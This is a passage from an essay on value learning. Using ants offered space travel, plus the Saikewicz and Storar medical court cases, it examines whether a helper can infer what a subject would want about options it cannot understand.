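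She starts out 60% confident that the ants want to travel. Then she sees an ant pick a large crumb over a small one. Both reward functions assign the same values to the crumbs, so both give this choice the same probability, and her confidence stays at 60%. If L is the probability of everything she sees the ants do in a thousand observations, her confidence afterwards is

0.6 × L / (0.6 × L + 0.4 × L) = 0.6.

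L cancels because it is the same under both reward functions, so someone who started at 40% would still be at 40% after seeing the evidence. With ordinary preferences, observers who start with different priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. Here, the members of the ants' Council could disagree indefinitely without any of them making a mistake.

Taking an ant on a trip wouldn't help either. It would notice a dark box, some vibration and perhaps some sugar, and trying to get out would be evidence that it disliked the box, not the trip. A brain scan would find nothing in the ant that represents the trip. This ambiguity affects whether the helper should launch the ship, unlike a constant added to every reward, which never changes which option is best.

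Evidence can change the observer's estimate of a preference about something the subject cannot understand, but only through a link that she assumed in advance. Suppose she thinks that ants which like exploring would want to travel with a probability of 80%, and ants which prefer to stay near the nest with a probability of 30%. If she thinks the two kinds are equally likely, she starts at 55%. After watching the ants explore for a month, she concludes that they like exploring, and her estimate rises to 80%. She had assumed that 80% before she started watching, and nothing the ants do can show whether it is right.

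A milder version of the problem affects things that the subject does understand. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom, a preference he has never had the chance to show by running away from one. A person can demonstrate only some of her values, so an AI could match all of those and still be wrong about the rest. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem, and points out that it gets worse as the AI becomes more capable. A program that only picks the next song needs to know very little about its user, and it can also use data from other listeners, as Spotify does. No such data exist for events that have never happened.

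### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, who studies how different minds form concepts, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that an observer and its subject may not share a list of outcomes. In the example so far, the observer and the ants have shared one, and the ants failed to understand only one item on it.

People mostly care about things beyond what they see and hear. Someone who wants her friends to be happy would not be satisfied if they only looked happy. But she infers friends, happiness and even trees from the light and sound that reach her. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. Her values are therefore a function of variables in her own model of the world, and those variables may not match anything in the world itself. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, they correspond to.

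Wentworth's main example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing a helper does can satisfy or frustrate that want. This may not matter much if ghosts are a minor interest, because the helper can attend to everything else she wants. It matters more if pleasing her ancestors' ghosts is also her reason for being honest and looking after her family.

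Other variables correspond to something real but never affect what the person does. She may want people she will never meet to be happy, but if she can't affect them, she will make the same choices whether or not she cares about them. Wentworth explains that she can have such a value without ever thinking about these people, because to choose well she only has to compare the things her choice would change. Two reward functions that differ only about distant strangers therefore predict the same behaviour, just like the two that differ about space travel. Unlike in the space travel case, she could tell somebody what she cares about.

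Showing a person the outcomes and asking her to rank them can also go wrong. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds. In some of them, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. She ranks a world low if the pictures happen to include a news report showing a mass grave, but usually they don't, and she doesn't notice the genocide. The AI concludes that she wants genocides to stay out of the news. To draw her attention to the killings, it would have had to know already that she would care about them.

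A helper has to decide whose model of the world to use, which Wentworth describes as a dilemma. If it uses the subject's model, it will make bad predictions. A helper limited to an ant's model would know nothing about microbes, and would be as useless in an epidemic as the humans in Conitzer's first memoir. If it uses its own model, it will make good predictions, but the subject's values may be undefined in that model because they depend on variables it may not contain.

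It helps to find out which concepts the subject uses. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) finds that an observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning but ignores the subject's concepts can make systematic errors about what the subject values. Inferring the concepts and the values together reduces these errors. The helper still has to translate the subject's concepts into its own.

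### Translating a goal into a better model

The same problem can arise within a single agent when it learns something new. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to model the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its goal no longer refers to anything in its model, and it can't plan until it fixes this. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

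His solution is to translate states instead of goals. For each state s of the new model, a function φ gives the probability that s corresponds to each state o of the old model. If U is the agent's old utility function, which assigns a value to each old state, then the value of a new state is the average

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all the old states.

The difficult part is finding φ. De Blanc searches for the pair of translations, one in each direction, that gives the smallest total mismatch between the two models' predictions. To test a candidate, a program translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the result back. This should match what the new model predicts directly. The program runs the same test in the other direction and also checks that both models predict the same sensations.

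De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand and wants to be at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five places. The best translation from ten runs of the program matched the ends to the ends, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It divided the new middle place almost equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore gets a value of 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would expect.

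The result is less obvious if the agent had wanted to be in the third of the four places. The same translation gives the fourth place in the longer corridor a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, so the agent should go to the fourth. But the old third place was both third from the left and second from the right, which are different places in the longer corridor. The method favours second from the right because that makes the two models fit together best, regardless of why the agent wanted to stand there.

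De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. That last assumption is reasonable for an agent that has revised its own model of the world, but not for comparing a human with an ant, because their senses are very different.

One way to avoid ontological crises is to define the agent's goal in terms of its sensations, which stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and its sensations are only a proxy that it might learn to manipulate. The same objection applies to helping someone else. If a helper defined an ant's goal as smelling its nestmates, the helper could meet that goal with an artificial scent when no nestmates were there.

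### Which ants are nestmates?

Many ants recognise members of their colony by scent. Suppose the workers in a colony are all daughters of the same queen, and all of them, but no other ants, carry the colony's scent. A worker feeds its nestmates and attacks strangers. Its concept of a nestmate tracks both scent and descent, and since the two always coincide, it has never had to distinguish them.

Then the humans who serve the colony learn to make the scent and to wash it off. There are now four kinds of ant instead of two:

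| Ant | A nestmate by scent? | A nestmate by descent? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member of the colony | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary stranger | No | No |
| Stranger sprayed with the colony's scent | Yes | No |
| Daughter of the queen with her scent washed off | No | Yes |

A flood is coming, and the humans can save either 100 sprayed strangers or 100 washed daughters. They want to save as many nestmates as possible, as the worker would want. Everything the worker did before the spray existed fits equally well whether scent or kinship is what matters to it. If the humans are 60% confident that it is scent, they expect to save 60 nestmates by rescuing the strangers and 40 by rescuing the daughters. If they are 40% confident, the numbers are reversed.

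If the humans spray a stranger with the colony's scent and the worker feeds it, they still can't tell whether the worker cares about scent or descent. A worker that cares about descent but judges it by scent would be fooled into feeding the stranger too. To separate the two readings, the humans would have to give the worker some other sign of who its sisters are and see whether it responds. No such experiment is possible if the worker has no concept of descent beyond "nestmate" and can detect it only by smell.

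De Blanc's method would mostly count sprayed strangers as nestmates if they also behaved like nestmates, because they produce the same sensations in the worker. If they ate the colony's eggs, they would match the old concept of a stranger better, and the translation would have to balance their behavior against those sensations. The answer would depend on how well the two models predict each other. But the worker's concept may not contain an answer, in which case the humans would be making a decision for the worker while believing that they had discovered its answer.

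Human concepts can also turn out to cover two things that had always gone together. Until fertility clinics began using donated eggs, the woman who gave birth to a child was always its genetic mother. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses a similar example from physics. In Newton's physics an object has one mass, but special relativity has two quantities that could be called its mass. One stays the same as the object speeds up, and the other has doubled by 87% of the speed of light. At everyday speeds they are too close to tell apart. Armstrong calls extending a concept sensibly to such new situations "concept extrapolation", and he discusses whether there is only one right way to do it.

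People dealt with both cases by arguing about them. They could argue because they understood the new technology or theory and could see what each way of extending the concept would commit them to. The worker ant can't take part in such a discussion, so its helpers need some other guide.

### Do all good models share some concepts?

The ant and the humans live in the same world, and that may limit how different their concepts can be. Wentworth argues that an alien with a very different model of the world would still notice trees, because examining one tree tells you a lot about others. He proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims: that a small amount of information about a thing is enough to predict its effects far away, that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many kinds of mind will arrive at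 the same concepts.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a precise version of part of this. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if you can work out its value from either part alone and, once you know that value, learning about one part doesn't help you predict the other. The temperature of a gas in a closed container roughly meets both conditions. You can measure it in any small region of the gas, and once you know it, knowing the exact positions of the molecules in one region barely helps you predict those in another.

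Wentworth and Lorell show that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, its value follows from any variables Bob uses, provided that Bob's also account for everything the two parts have in common. Each part alone contains enough information to determine Alice's variable, so the parts have this information in common, and Bob's variables must include it. Without further assumptions, Alice can be sure of a translation only if her variable is a natural latent, because Bob might use either part as his variable, and hers must be recoverable from that part alone.

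If the ant is Alice and the human is Bob, the theorem solves half of Wentworth's dilemma. Whenever an ant's concept is a natural latent, the human's model contains it in some form, so the ant's values are defined in that model. The two need to agree only about the relevant parts of the world, so the ant's ignorance of microbes doesn't matter.

"Nestmate" passes the test before the humans use the spray, because scent alone or descent alone would be enough to identify a nestmate, even if the ant could make predictions about descent. Suppose that half of the ants it meets are daughters of its queen, and that the humans have altered the scent of 1% of each group. Smelling an ant then leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about its descent. The uncertainty rises to 0.47 bits if they alter 10%, and to a full bit at 50%, where scent gives no information about descent. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows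 for small errors, so the translation is still nearly exact when altered ants are rare, but it fails when they are common, which is when the humans most need to know what the ant means by "nestmate".

Natural latents also don't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. *A Test Suite for Concepts* says that the research on them has too few examples worked out in any detail.

There is some evidence about whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, but it comes from AI models. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the apparent similarity arose because the standard scores depend on model size. After correcting for this, it found that the models still placed the same things close together, but it found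 little evidence that their overall arrangements matched. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used a different measure and found that the broad pattern of relations also matched in all 204 pairs of models tested, while exact distances matched much less well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these disagreements come largely from the choice of measure, and that it is still unclear whether the overall arrangements converge.

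These results are encouraging for translation between AI models, but the models resemble one another much more than an ant resembles a person. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts mainly because they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. A tarantula, for example, would not understand what Bulgaria is. Different goals can lead to different concepts even when everything else is the same. The post describes two programs that colour the squares of a six-by-six grid. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the middle black and the rim white. The first would probably develop a concept of "top half" and the second a concept of "rim".

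A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis replied in the comments that agents with different goals and limits should still arrive at the same concepts if they become capable at a wide range of tasks. Very capable agents need nearly all the natural concepts, while narrower or weaker ones typically use only some. For example, people cannot see radio waves but developed a concept of them as their abilities grew.

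If that reply is right, a helper can find most of the ant's concepts among its own, and could then tell what the ant's existing values are about. But the ant would still lack other concepts, and a shared concept of a crumb does not determine how an ant would rank a journey through space.

### Deriving new preferences from old ones

De Font-Reaulx thinks values are structured so that an observer can infer many of a person's values from their other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from things nearly everyone wants, such as staying healthy.

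He puts this into a formula. The value of an outcome o to someone is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes,

where r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome is the expected value of that other outcome if o happens, minus its expected value if o does not happen. For example, take a woman called Miriam, for whom having the flu is worth −100 and not having it is worth 0. If she thinks that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%, the vaccine's impact is −5 − (−20) = 15. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, being vaccinated is worth 15 to her.

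An ordinary reward function can record that Miriam values being vaccinated, but not why. De Font-Reaulx warns that an observer using inverse reinforcement learning may conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. A helper acting on that conclusion might keep vaccinating her after the flu had disappeared.

This approach works for many things the subject cannot understand, because it often knows their results well. Ants have no concept of an anteater farm, but they can presumably represent nestmates being eaten, which happened often because of the farms in Conitzer's second memoir. They have no concept of a germ either, but a helper that knew about germs could infer that disinfecting the nest would prevent deaths. A dog cannot understand an insurance policy, which matters to it only because of what happens at the vet's. Many of the options that a stronger party could offer are probably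 like this.

De Font-Reaulx's formula also fits the equal-likelihood argument. The subject's choices can't connect the options it understands with those it doesn't, so the connection has to come from the prior, and the formula is a principled way to build that prior.

However, the formula uses the subject's own probabilities, and an ant has no beliefs about the consequences of relativistic travel. The helper has to substitute its own probabilities, which changes the result. For example, a dog that expects only pain from the vet gives the visit a low value, while an owner who combines the dog's basic wants with her own knowledge of medicine gives it a high one. De Font-Reaulx asks, without settling the question, whether an AI should help a person smoke if he wants to only because he believes smoking is harmless. The dilemma is smaller with ants and spaceships, because the ant has no belief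 to override.

The other gap is r(o), the value of the option for its own sake. At 99.9% of the speed of light, an ant that spends a month on the ship comes home almost two years later. Suppose this raises the chance that all its nestmates have died from 5% to 85%, and such a loss is worth −50 to the ant. The impact is then −42.5 − (−2.5) = −40. If the journey itself must be worth between −10 and 10 to the ant, the total is between −50 and −30, and the humans should leave the ant at home. But they wanted to take it because they thought it might greatly value watching other colonies develop at high speed. If that could be worth 100 to the ant, the known effects aren't enough to decide whether to take it, and nothing the ant has ever done is evidence of how much it would value the journey.

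A helper could set r(o) to zero for anything the subject can't represent, on the grounds that nobody can value a thing for its own sake without any idea of it. This rule is reasonable and would make the calculation much easier, but it is a normative assumption. Whether it is true depends on whether there is a fact about what the subject would want if it understood.

Finally, the helper has to know which of the subject's wants are basic. It doesn't know this about the worker ant, which may value the right scent for its own sake or only as a sign that another ant is a sister. De Font-Reaulx's formula gives a different answer in each case.

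### Using the subject's own standards

Some researchers would let the subject's own standards guide the translation. People often trust someone else's judgement over their own, even about things they care about. A man who wants to be rid of an infection may have only a vague idea of what an infection is, but he believes that his doctor can tell better than he can whether it has gone. That belief is enough for her to pursue his goal using concepts he could never understand.

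But she has to go by whether he is actually well, not by whether he agrees that he is, because she could talk him into agreeing.

This approach would work for many people who depend on a more capable AI, since they can say what would make them trust its judgement. It may even help people whose way of life is based on a false belief. A family that has organised its life around its ancestors might not trust its first reaction to learning that the ancestors' ghosts don't exist. But its members could say whose advice they would want before deciding how to live, and a helper could respect that.

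Animals can't say which evidence they trust more, but their behaviour sometimes shows it. If a dog runs up to a man in its owner's coat, sniffs him and walks away, it treats smell as a better guide than clothes to who its owner is. A helper can infer that a robot in the owner's coat would be no substitute for her. If the robot also smelled like her, the helper would need to know whether the dog treats anything as more reliable than smell, such as her voice or how she plays.

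An ant that judges nestmates only by smell has nothing that could overrule the smell, but a helper cannot conclude from this that the ant cares only about scent. A person who can judge whether her friends are happy only from their faces and voices still wants them to be happy, not just to look and sound happy.

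## Is there a fact about what the subject would want if it understood?

An ant that judges nestmates only by smell can't say whether scent or kinship matters to it, but it might have an answer if it understood the difference. Conitzer's Council applies this idea to spaceships, asking what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council's members are arguing about something real only if that question has an answer, and even then they may be badly placed to find it.

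### Wanting with better information

People routinely allow for ignorance when they work out what someone else wants. Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) gives the example of a thirsty man who stops wanting to drink from a glass when he learns that it contains poison. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. A friend who knew this and handed him box A would have done what he said without helping him. A subject's idealised preference is what it would want if it knew more or reasoned better, and Fred's is for box B.

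The philosopher Peter Railton used this idea to define what is good for a person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) summarises his view as the claim that something is good for a woman if and only if a fully informed version of her, contemplating her situation, would want her to want it. The definition relies on what the informed version would want for the woman, rather than for herself, because the two may need different things. If the woman is lost, her informed version knows the way and doesn't need a map, but would want her to have one.

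Railton was defining welfare, but the same construction can define a preference. A subject prefers one option it cannot understand to another if an improved version of it, which understood both, would choose the first for the subject as it is now. Under this definition, there would be a true answer to whether ants want to travel in space, but the observer would have no new evidence about what it is.

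The words "as it is now" change the answer. An ordinary ant on the Council's spaceship would not know that it was watching other colonies develop at high speed. An improved ant would realise this, and might advise its ordinary self to stay at home even if the improved ant would have loved the trip. Many options that the subject cannot understand lose their appeal this way, because it can enjoy only the effects it can perceive. The proposal leaves more room for outcomes that a subject might want without ever perceiving them. For example, Conitzer wonders whether ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even if they had to live in slightly modified anthills.

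Yudkowsky's version is more ambitious because it corrects for more than ignorance. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should carry out humankind's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had matured further together and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI should act only where those wishes agree strongly enough. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone. If Fred would be horrified by the murder after growing in that direction, Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of what Fred wants.

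According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately after publishing it. The proposal still offers three rough measures of when such an extrapolation can be trusted. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how far the subject contradicts itself, as Fred would if he complained both when he got a banana and when he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the subject as it is now. At a short distance the subject would readily agree, at a medium distance it would need a long education first, and at a long distance it would find the result incomprehensible, as an ordinary ant would find an improved ant's thoughts about relativity.

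Yudkowsky trusts people's distant future selves more when they object than when they make requests. Suppose there is an 80% probability that people's unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

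### Would it still be an ant?

Conitzer doubts that the Council's question means anything, because to comprehend such possibilities "the ants would have to be different from what they are". Fred is still the same person after he learns which box the diamond is in, but an ant can't learn about relativity by adding one more fact to what it knows. It would need language, mathematics, a much longer memory and probably an interest in things other than food.

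Whoever designs the improved ant has to decide how curious it will be, how attached to its nestmates and how afraid of the unfamiliar. The ordinary ant's wants don't settle these choices, which could easily determine whether the improved ant likes the idea of a colony on Mars. Yudkowsky similarly jokes that someone could imagine replacing Fred with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves, and call the result Fred's volition, but calling it that wouldn't make it so.

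Parents make decisions for their children by considering what they will want as adults, and although children change enormously, they normally do become those adults. Under Conitzer's ban on enhancement, however, no ant will ever become the improved ant, so nobody will later be able to approve of what the Council decided or object to it.

Another reply is that an adviser needn't resemble whoever it advises. A vet, for example, can give good advice about a dog's infection. But the dog's owner follows that advice because the vet knows what is good for dogs, whereas the Council was trying to find out what the ants want. An improved ant was supposed to have special authority on that subject because it was, in some sense, the same ant.

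Connie Rosati has questioned whether even people's informed selves have authority over what is good for them. According to a review by Norlin (1995), her argument starts from the requirement that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, says Rosati faults accounts that appeal to informed selves for identifying a person with her current motivations, when she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies by counting those ideals among the person's motivations. This helps in the case of a woman who wishes she were braver, because her informed self can take that wish into account, but not in the case of an ant, which has no such ideals as far as anyone knows.

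Shemmer objects that an informed self can't reasonably want a person to want something that it would be irrational for her to want. Whether wanting it is rational depends on how she could come to want it, so what the informed self could reliably convey to her limits what it could recommend. An improved ant could convey nothing about Mars to an ordinary ant, so on this reading it could never want the ordinary ant to want to go there.

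The Council can avoid this objection by asking what the improved ant would want the humans to do for the ordinary ant, instead of what it would want the ordinary ant to want. The humans would build the ship anyway, so the ordinary ant doesn't need to have a desire about it. But this change removes the last requirement that the ordinary ant be able to share the improved ant's view.

### More than one way to improve an ant

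Suppose the Council knows of ten procedures that would each give an ant a perfect understanding of space travel. Some make the ant clever mainly by increasing its curiosity, others by strengthening its memory of its nestmates. Seven of the resulting ants would want the humans to found a colony on Mars for the ordinary ants, and three would not.

The 70% figure would be the probability that the ants want the colony only if one of the ten procedures were the right one and the Council didn't know which. If there is a 70% chance that the diamond is in box B, opening the box would show whether it is there. The Council, however, has already looked at all ten results and has nothing left to check.

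Perhaps the right procedure is the one that changes the ant least, but the Council would need a way to measure change. It could require the improved ant to keep all the ordinary ant's preferences about crumbs, nests and anteaters, but all ten improved ants might pass that test and still disagree about Mars. If it counted new brain cells instead, it would have to explain why an ant with fewer extra cells speaks for the ordinary ant better than one with more.

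Yudkowsky faces the same difficulty with people. In his example, Fred comes from a hunter-gatherer people that has never heard of AI. Fred would need years of education before he could specify how an AI should work, and slightly different histories would lead him to different designs. Yudkowsky answers that a person's wishes should be extrapolated in the way that person would wish. A woman might say that she trusts what she would conclude after careful study, but not after joining a cult, and so she herself rules out some ways of extrapolating her wishes. An ant has no wishes about how its wishes should be extrapolated, so Yudkowsky's answer doesn't rule out any method for ants.

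Some conclusions about what the subject would want don't depend on how it comes to understand. Fred knows nothing about paperclips or solar systems, but Yudkowsky is surely right that he wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. That would destroy nearly everything Fred already cares about, so he would object after any education that left his basic wants intact.

### Comparing lives from the inside

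An improved version of the subject also has to compare the options fairly. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) describes people choosing between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. Each option would turn them into people with different values, so it is unclear whose standpoint they should use to compare the two.

Giving somebody more information doesn't obviously solve this. She may need to have faith to know what a religious life is like from the inside, and to be without it to know what a secular life is like. She could live one life and then the other, but the second would affect how she remembered the first, so her preference might depend on the order in which she lived them.

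Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that it is unworkable to identify a person's well-being with what she would prefer if fully informed. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he argues that the limitations such accounts remove are part of what lets people value things as they do. A villager may love her village partly because she has never seen another. Someone who has seen every village in the world knows more but can't appreciate this one in the same way.

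An ant improved enough to do calculus might be a poor judge of an ordinary ant's life. Following a scent trail may absorb an ordinary ant completely, if ants have experiences at all. The improved ant might find the same trail unbearably dull, and might advise humans to end such lives or transform them. People make a milder version of this mistake about one another, as when outsiders assume that patients with locked-in syndrome must be miserable. The improved ant would have better information than those outsiders, but it would still judge the ordinary ant's life by how much a far more capable creature would lose by living it.

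This problem arises only when the options involve different ways of valuing things. The thirsty man doesn't need to compare two kinds of life to know he doesn't want poison. Similarly, an improved ant that understood fungi could ask the humans to disinfect the nest without deciding whether calculus is better than a scent trail.

### Discovering an answer or creating one

If there were already a fact about what is good for ants, an improved ant might be useful in the way a good witness is. A jury gives more weight to a witness who stood close to a crime in good light, because something happened and she was well placed to see it. If ten improved ants disagreed about what is good for ants, some of them would be mistaken, and better procedures should bring their answers closer together.

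But philosophers who appeal to idealised responses usually take the response to constitute the fact, not to track it, according to an observation quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's 1994 paper. If the response constitutes the fact, there is no earlier fact for it to report. The choice of procedure then helps create the answer, and the Council can't check that answer against anything else.

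Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, points out that people's actual wants can fail to lead them towards what would benefit them, which is a reason to idealise those wants. His example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. This is a good reason to give her more information, but a weaker reason to give an ant a new mind, because the woman already cares about having a happy marriage, and the ant doesn't care about anything the new mind would help it to see.

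Conitzer thinks moral realism matters here for a similar reason. Moral realism is the view that there are facts about right and wrong, whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is true, he suggests, people may feel more comfortable entrusting themselves to a superintelligent AI, which would probably be better than they are at finding those facts. The AI might then act on them, either by its own inclination or because people had pushed it far enough in that direction for it to work out the rest. If moral realism is false, the AI has no true standard to follow in cases its instructions don't cover, and people will probably find it harder to avoid unintended consequences.

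Even so, what is right may differ from what the weaker party wants. Conitzer asks whether people would accept letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards if that turned out to be the right thing. So moral realism could give the Council an answer to a different question from the one it was asking.

If the Council falls back on maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, Conitzer thinks that this too would mostly express the Council's own conclusions about what is good for them. Those conclusions might be correct if moral realism is true. But they would match what the ants want only if the ants wanted pleasure and the absence of pain above everything else, and the way they defend the nest makes that doubtful.

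### Two courts and a question

Judges have had to decide whether this kind of question makes sense. In April 1976, doctors found that Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old resident of a Massachusetts state school, had a fatal form of leukaemia. He had a profound intellectual disability, with a mental age under three, and communicated by gestures and grunts. Chemotherapy offered him a 30 to 40% chance of remission, probably lasting two to thirteen months, but it would make him very ill first. Without it, he would probably die within weeks or months, with little pain.

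Most people who can choose accept chemotherapy in this situation. But Saikewicz would not have understood why strangers were hurting him. The drugs had to go into a vein for 12 or 24 hours a day, for up to five days, and doctors expected staff would have to restrain him. The first judge ordered that he receive no chemotherapy, and the state's highest court upheld the order. Saikewicz died that September of pneumonia, without pain.

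In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, Liacos (1977) wrote for the court that the decision should be the one Saikewicz would make if he were competent but took into account his "present and future incompetency". This is very close to Railton's formula, because the imaginary competent Saikewicz understands leukaemia but is choosing for a man who does not and never will.

Liacos also explained why most patients' choice had no direct bearing on Saikewicz's. Other patients know what the pain is for, and hope helps them bear it. A fair comparison would require asking what people would choose if they knew only that something unfamiliar would hurt them, that they would have to go somewhere strange and might be tied down, and that the benefits depended on ideas of time and death they could not grasp. This thought experiment takes understanding away from other people instead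 of adding it to Saikewicz. Researchers could ask people this question, but the respondents would have spent their lives understanding time and death.

It is hard to see what the court gained by imagining a Saikewicz who could understand his situation. A court-appointed guardian had already reached the same conclusion from the same facts by asking what was in his best interests. Saikewicz's inability to understand or cooperate was particular to him, but it made the treatment worse for him on either approach. Nothing in his life showed how he would weigh months of extra life against weeks of pain. The court gave a longer life the same weight for him as for anyone else. That was a decent way to treat him, but it wasn't based on anything the court had learned about his preferences.

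Liacos quotes a law professor's warning that the method does not allow anyone to attribute to a person preferences he never had. The same passage recommends that, when a person's preferences are unknown, others should use those that a reasonable, competent person in his situation would have. This recommendation describes what the court did better than the court's own claim that its test was primarily subjective. According to *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), a guide to Massachusetts practice, however, judges still had to determine what the person would decide if competent, and could not authorise a treatment merely because it was in that person's best interests.

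New York's highest court refused to ask what John Storar would want if he understood his situation. Storar, who was 52 and had a mental age of about 18 months, had incurable bladder cancer and was losing blood. Transfusions every 8 to 15 days replaced it, and doctors generally expected him to live another three to six months. His mother, who visited him almost every day, asked the staff to stop the transfusions. He plainly disliked them and tried to avoid them, so she believed he would want them to end, although she said she couldn't tell whether he wanted to live. Two lower courts had sided with her.

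Wachtler (1981) rejected their approach in *Eichner v. Dillon*, an opinion that also covered Storar's case. Storar had never been able to make a reasoned decision about treatment, so the court called it "unrealistic" to try to determine what he would want if he were competent. A witness had compared this to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" The court treated Storar as an infant instead, and held that a parent may not refuse treatment that would keep a child from bleeding to death.

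The other patient was Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic order who was in a permanent vegetative state. Years earlier, during a discussion of a similar case, he had said he would want none of this "extraordinary business", and he repeated the view two months before he entered hospital. The court allowed his respirator to be removed. Because he had already stated his wishes, it did not have to imagine what he would want if he could understand his situation.

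The question about snow is less damaging than it sounds. The answer is yes if winter means the cold, snowy part of the year, and no if it means certain months. The question is badly specified, but an answer that fits neither definition would still be wrong. Asking what a competent Storar would want may be similar, with several acceptable answers depending on which of his traits one keeps.

The two rulings are an imperfect test of the two approaches because the treatments were so different. Chemotherapy would have made Saikewicz much sicker, whereas after a transfusion Storar had the energy to walk, run and steal cigarette butts. A Massachusetts judge might well have ordered the transfusions too. But the New York courts all considered the same man, and those that asked what he would want reached the opposite result from the one that refused to ask. They also disagreed about the facts. Judge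 Jones, who dissented in part, noted that the trial court had not found that the transfusions would improve Storar's life or determined how much they would extend it, and that staff had recently had to tie down his arm.

None of the judges considered a smaller improvement in Storar's understanding. According to the trial court's opinion in *Storar, Matter of*, he seemed to have made "a primitive connection" between the blood going into him and the blood coming out. He was partly right, because the clots in his urine did increase after a transfusion. Nothing suggests that he also connected the transfusions with feeling well enough to run about. Knowing this would not have required any concept of cancer or death, since he already understood both the needle and the running. He would have been almost the same man with that knowledge, though nobody can be sure what he would have chosen.

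### One answer, several or none

There are three positions the Council could take on its question, and each changes what its investigations could achieve.

| Is there a fact about what the ants would want? | What it would mean if Council members disagree | What more evidence about ants could do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, exactly one answer is correct | At least one of them is wrong | Help, if it shows which improved ant is the right one |
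| There is a range of admissible answers | They may all be describing admissible answers | Narrow the range, though perhaps never to one |
| No | None of them can be right | Nothing, on this question |

Suppose there are three candidates for the improved ant, and they judge a colony on Mars to be worth −50, 10 and 60 to the ordinary ants. If exactly one candidate is correct and the Council has no idea which, it can give each a probability of one third. The expected value is then about 7, which slightly favours the colony. This treats the problem as ordinary uncertainty about a preference. But evidence from ordinary ants may never change those probabilities, so the fact could exist without the Council ever being able to learn it. Anyone who thinks one candidate is correct also has to say what makes it correct, and neither the smallest change nor the fullest information has turned out to be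 enough.

If all three candidates are admissible, their average does not estimate anything, and the Council should infer only what the candidates agree on. They disagree about Mars, so the ants have no preference for or against the colony. If the same three candidates value disinfecting the nest at 40, 60 and 90, the ants do want that, although there is no exact figure for how much. On this view, the ants can have an idealised preference about one subject and none about another.

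If there is no fact at all about what the ants would want if they understood, the Council should stop attributing views about Mars to them and admit that it is deciding on other grounds. It could still infer that disinfectant would benefit them by their own standards, because that follows from what ordinary ants already want.

The middle position fits the cases best. Fred's choice between the boxes has one admissible answer, since every reasonable way of informing him leads to box B. His design for an AI has many, but none of them involves filling the solar system with paperclips. The range of admissible answers widens as more of the improved subject's mind has to come from the improvement, and it narrows when the subject has its own standards for what counts as an improvement. People have such standards, so their idealised preferences may stay fairly definite well beyond what they now understand.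 For ants, the range probably includes both enthusiasm for Mars and horror at it. If so, the Council would learn no more from its question than if the question had no answer.

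## What can the stronger party do where the inference fails?

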